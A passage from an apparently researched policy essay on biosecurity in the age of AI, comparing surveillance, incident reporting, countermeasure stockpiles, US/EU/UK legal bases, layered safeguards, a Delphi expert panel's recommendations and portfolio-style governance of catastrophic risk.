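The lack of binding rules that Hanke and colleagues found applies to the United States, the European Union and the United Kingdom. The American policy of July 2026 provides only for monitoring AI. The EU's AI Act regulates AI more generally. UK Research and Innovation says its grant conditions ensure that researchers consider misuse, but it has published little about how it applies them.

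### Surveillance, incident reports and countermeasures

Early detection means fewer cases when the response begins, whether the germ came from a laboratory, a weapon or a farm animal.

There is fairly good evidence that surveillance works when it looks for a known disease in a known group. In simulations by Cohen and colleagues, weekly testing of laboratory staff substantially reduced the chance of an outbreak. Detecting an unfamiliar disease across a whole country is harder, and false alarms can ruin a system's credibility, as happened with BioWatch. The benefit of surveillance also depends on the response, since an early alert doesn't help if officials ignore it.

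Incident reporting works more slowly. A laboratory that reports a faulty seal can help others check theirs, and a health agency that reports a faulty forecasting tool can warn other users. Reporting is also the only one of the five measures that could produce the missing data on how AI failures affect outbreaks. But people tend to report less when they expect punishment. The new American policies on risky research and DNA orders both rely on reporting, and the director of the National Institutes of Health, quoted by Nextgov, says researchers, institutions and funders "will be held accountable" for reporting high-risk research. This accountability may improve compliance with formal duties but still discourage a junior scientist from admitting a near miss.

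Reports of suspicious behaviour are a different case, because they are meant to catch someone. Monrad, Schmitt and Alexanian (2026), who work for Sentinel Bio, a non-profit that funds biosecurity projects, write in *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* that passing signals of misuse to law enforcement is increasingly important. A supplier that refuses an order protects itself, but a report might also help the police stop the same person elsewhere.

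Masks and ventilators are more robust countermeasures than a stockpile of one vaccine because they help against many diseases. A shortage of ventilators caused most of the deaths in the Munich model, although that result depends on the invented disease. A vaccine can be far more effective against the disease it targets, but a new one takes months to develop and manufacture. It therefore makes sense to both stockpile equipment and keep vaccine manufacturing capacity ready.

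The legal basis for these measures is mostly older than the debate about AI.

| | United States | European Union | United Kingdom |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Disease surveillance | State laws require doctors and laboratories to report listed diseases. States share the data with the federal government voluntarily. | Member states must notify one another of serious cross-border health threats. | Doctors and laboratories must report listed diseases. |
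| Laboratory incidents | Laboratories must report releases of certain listed agents. | Employers must report accidents that may have released an agent that can cause severe illness. | Employers have a similar duty. |
| Countermeasures | Federal law provides for a national stockpile. | Joint purchasing exists, and new legislation would support manufacturing. | The government holds stockpiles largely as a matter of policy. |

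The European Parliament approved the new Critical Medicines Act by 592 votes to 35 on 25 November 2026. According to the Parliament's *EU:n lääkealaa koskevat uudet säännöt* (2026), the Act will support factories for critical medicines, including vaccines, and let groups of at least five countries buy medicines together. It is meant mainly for ordinary shortages, which is an advantage because a factory that makes medicines every week is more likely to work in an emergency than one that stands idle.

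The laboratory rules in the table don't cover a forecasting tool that misleads a health agency. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents, but one agency could still record a biological accident while another records the AI fault that worsened it.

### Several layers of defence

CSIS's *Opportunities to Strengthen U.S. Biosecurity from AI-Enabled Bioterrorism* argues that no single intervention is enough, so governments need defences at several steps towards an attack. It concentrates on safeguards in AI models and oversight of DNA synthesis. It calls for more funding for NIST and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the US government's AI testing body. It also recommends that the centre test biological design tools and that the government develop a standard screening system that uses AI to look beyond lists of known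 agents.

Layered safeguards work best when the layers fail for different reasons. If two independent layers each miss 20 per cent of attempts, only 4 per cent get past both. If 10 per cent of attempts exploit a weakness the layers share, and each layer still misses 20 per cent overall, about 11 per cent get past both. A shared weakness is plausible because an unfamiliar design could get past both a model's safeguards and a screening system.

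CSIS's layers also all lie on a single path, from a malicious person to an attack. A leak from a laboratory that holds a pathogen legally would bypass both. Adding more layers to that path would make an attack harder but wouldn't better prepare the government for the other failures.

### What the biosecurity panel recommended

The Delphi study by Sabra and colleagues covers a wider range of measures. They interviewed 13 experts from Germany, Austria and Switzerland in February 2024. Twelve then took part in online surveys, and ten joined workshops. The participants came from public health institutes, the armed forces, universities and the DNA industry, but Sabra and colleagues didn't recruit AI specialists.

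The panel ranked awareness, education and training as the most effective ways to improve biosecurity. Preparedness and early detection came next, followed by vaccine platforms and emergency stocks of protective equipment. Most of these would help in several scenarios. Training is especially likely to, since procedural errors cause most recorded laboratory infections and the panel considered poor training one of the main weaknesses that could enable misuse.

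The experts agreed less on this ranking than the word "consensus" suggests. For rating-scale questions, Sabra and colleagues defined full consensus as at least 75 per cent of the experts choosing the same answer. For the top measures, they found only "strong tendential consensus", meaning that 75 per cent chose one of two neighbouring answers. Their weakest category allows three neighbouring answers, a standard that 12 people answering at random on a five-point scale would meet more than a fifth of the time. The panel reached full consensus on strengthening the Biological Weapons Convention and promoting non-proliferation, but it couldn't agree on how to raise awareness, its highest priority.

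Sabra and colleagues turned the results and earlier research into a cycle of four recommendations:

1. Raise awareness among scientists and the public.
2. Improve training and monitoring, including regular exercises in which a team looks for weaknesses.
3. Adapt regulation more quickly as technology changes.
4. Strengthen international treaties and find ways to verify compliance.

They also suggest spreading vaccine production across several sites, so that one failure can't stop all of it. They call the four parts "interdependent and equally important", which is hard to reconcile with the panel's own ranking and doesn't help a government that can afford only one or two of them. The recommendations are most useful as a checklist for spotting what a national strategy has left out.

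### A portfolio or a clear owner?

Undheim and Ahmad favour treating catastrophic risks as a portfolio and addressing the root causes they share. For example, reversing a budget cut that had weakened both AI testing and laboratory inspection would reduce two risks at once. The Stanford Existential Risks Initiative likewise says that people who study risks separately miss how one disaster leads to another.

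The earlier example also supports a portfolio. Suppose the government can split its money between the two measures, and each delivers benefits in proportion to its budget. If it spends 43 per cent on the targeted measure and 57 per cent on the general one, its worst regret is about 1.7, compared with 3 or 4 if it spends everything on one measure.

But a safeguard given half its budget often delivers much less than half its benefits. If each measure delivers only a quarter of its benefits on half its budget, an even split leaves a worst regret of 4.75, higher than choosing either measure alone. DNA screening may work this way, because a person whom one supplier turns away can try another. A government with a small budget may do better to fund one safeguard fully than to fund several partially.

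Portfolios can also have parts that nobody is in charge of. Monrad and colleagues say that several crucial parts of their strategy have no dedicated owner. They know of nobody working full-time on one particular problem that they must solve to meet their 2030 goals for DNA security. They were recruiting, so they had a reason to emphasise the vacancies, but the admission is still striking in a field that attracts open letters from AI executives and national security experts. Root causes are even harder to assign, because no agency can be responsible for distrust between governments in the way that one can be responsible for inspecting laboratories.

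Sentinel Bio's structure suggests that the two approaches are compatible. One person leads its work on DNA synthesis, and another is starting a programme on other points in the biological supply chain, such as contract laboratories. Each safeguard has someone responsible for it, while someone who looks across all of them can move money between them. The organisation also says it would give screening a lower priority if technical changes made it much less reliable. Undheim argues similarly for flexibility, comparing the governance of AI-enabled biology to whack-a-mole, in which early warning systems must keep changing as new hazards appear.

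Governments would also need to make someone responsible for the connections between safeguards. A health ministry may be responsible for surveillance and an AI regulator for testing models, yet neither may have checked what happens to surveillance when a widely used model fails. Whoever is responsible should have the authority to run that test and the money to fix any problems they find. Giving an agency the job isn't enough if its funding is uncertain. The new American screening policy assigns much of the technical work to NIST but makes those duties subject to available funding, and CSIS had already warned that the administration was proposing to cut NIST's budget.
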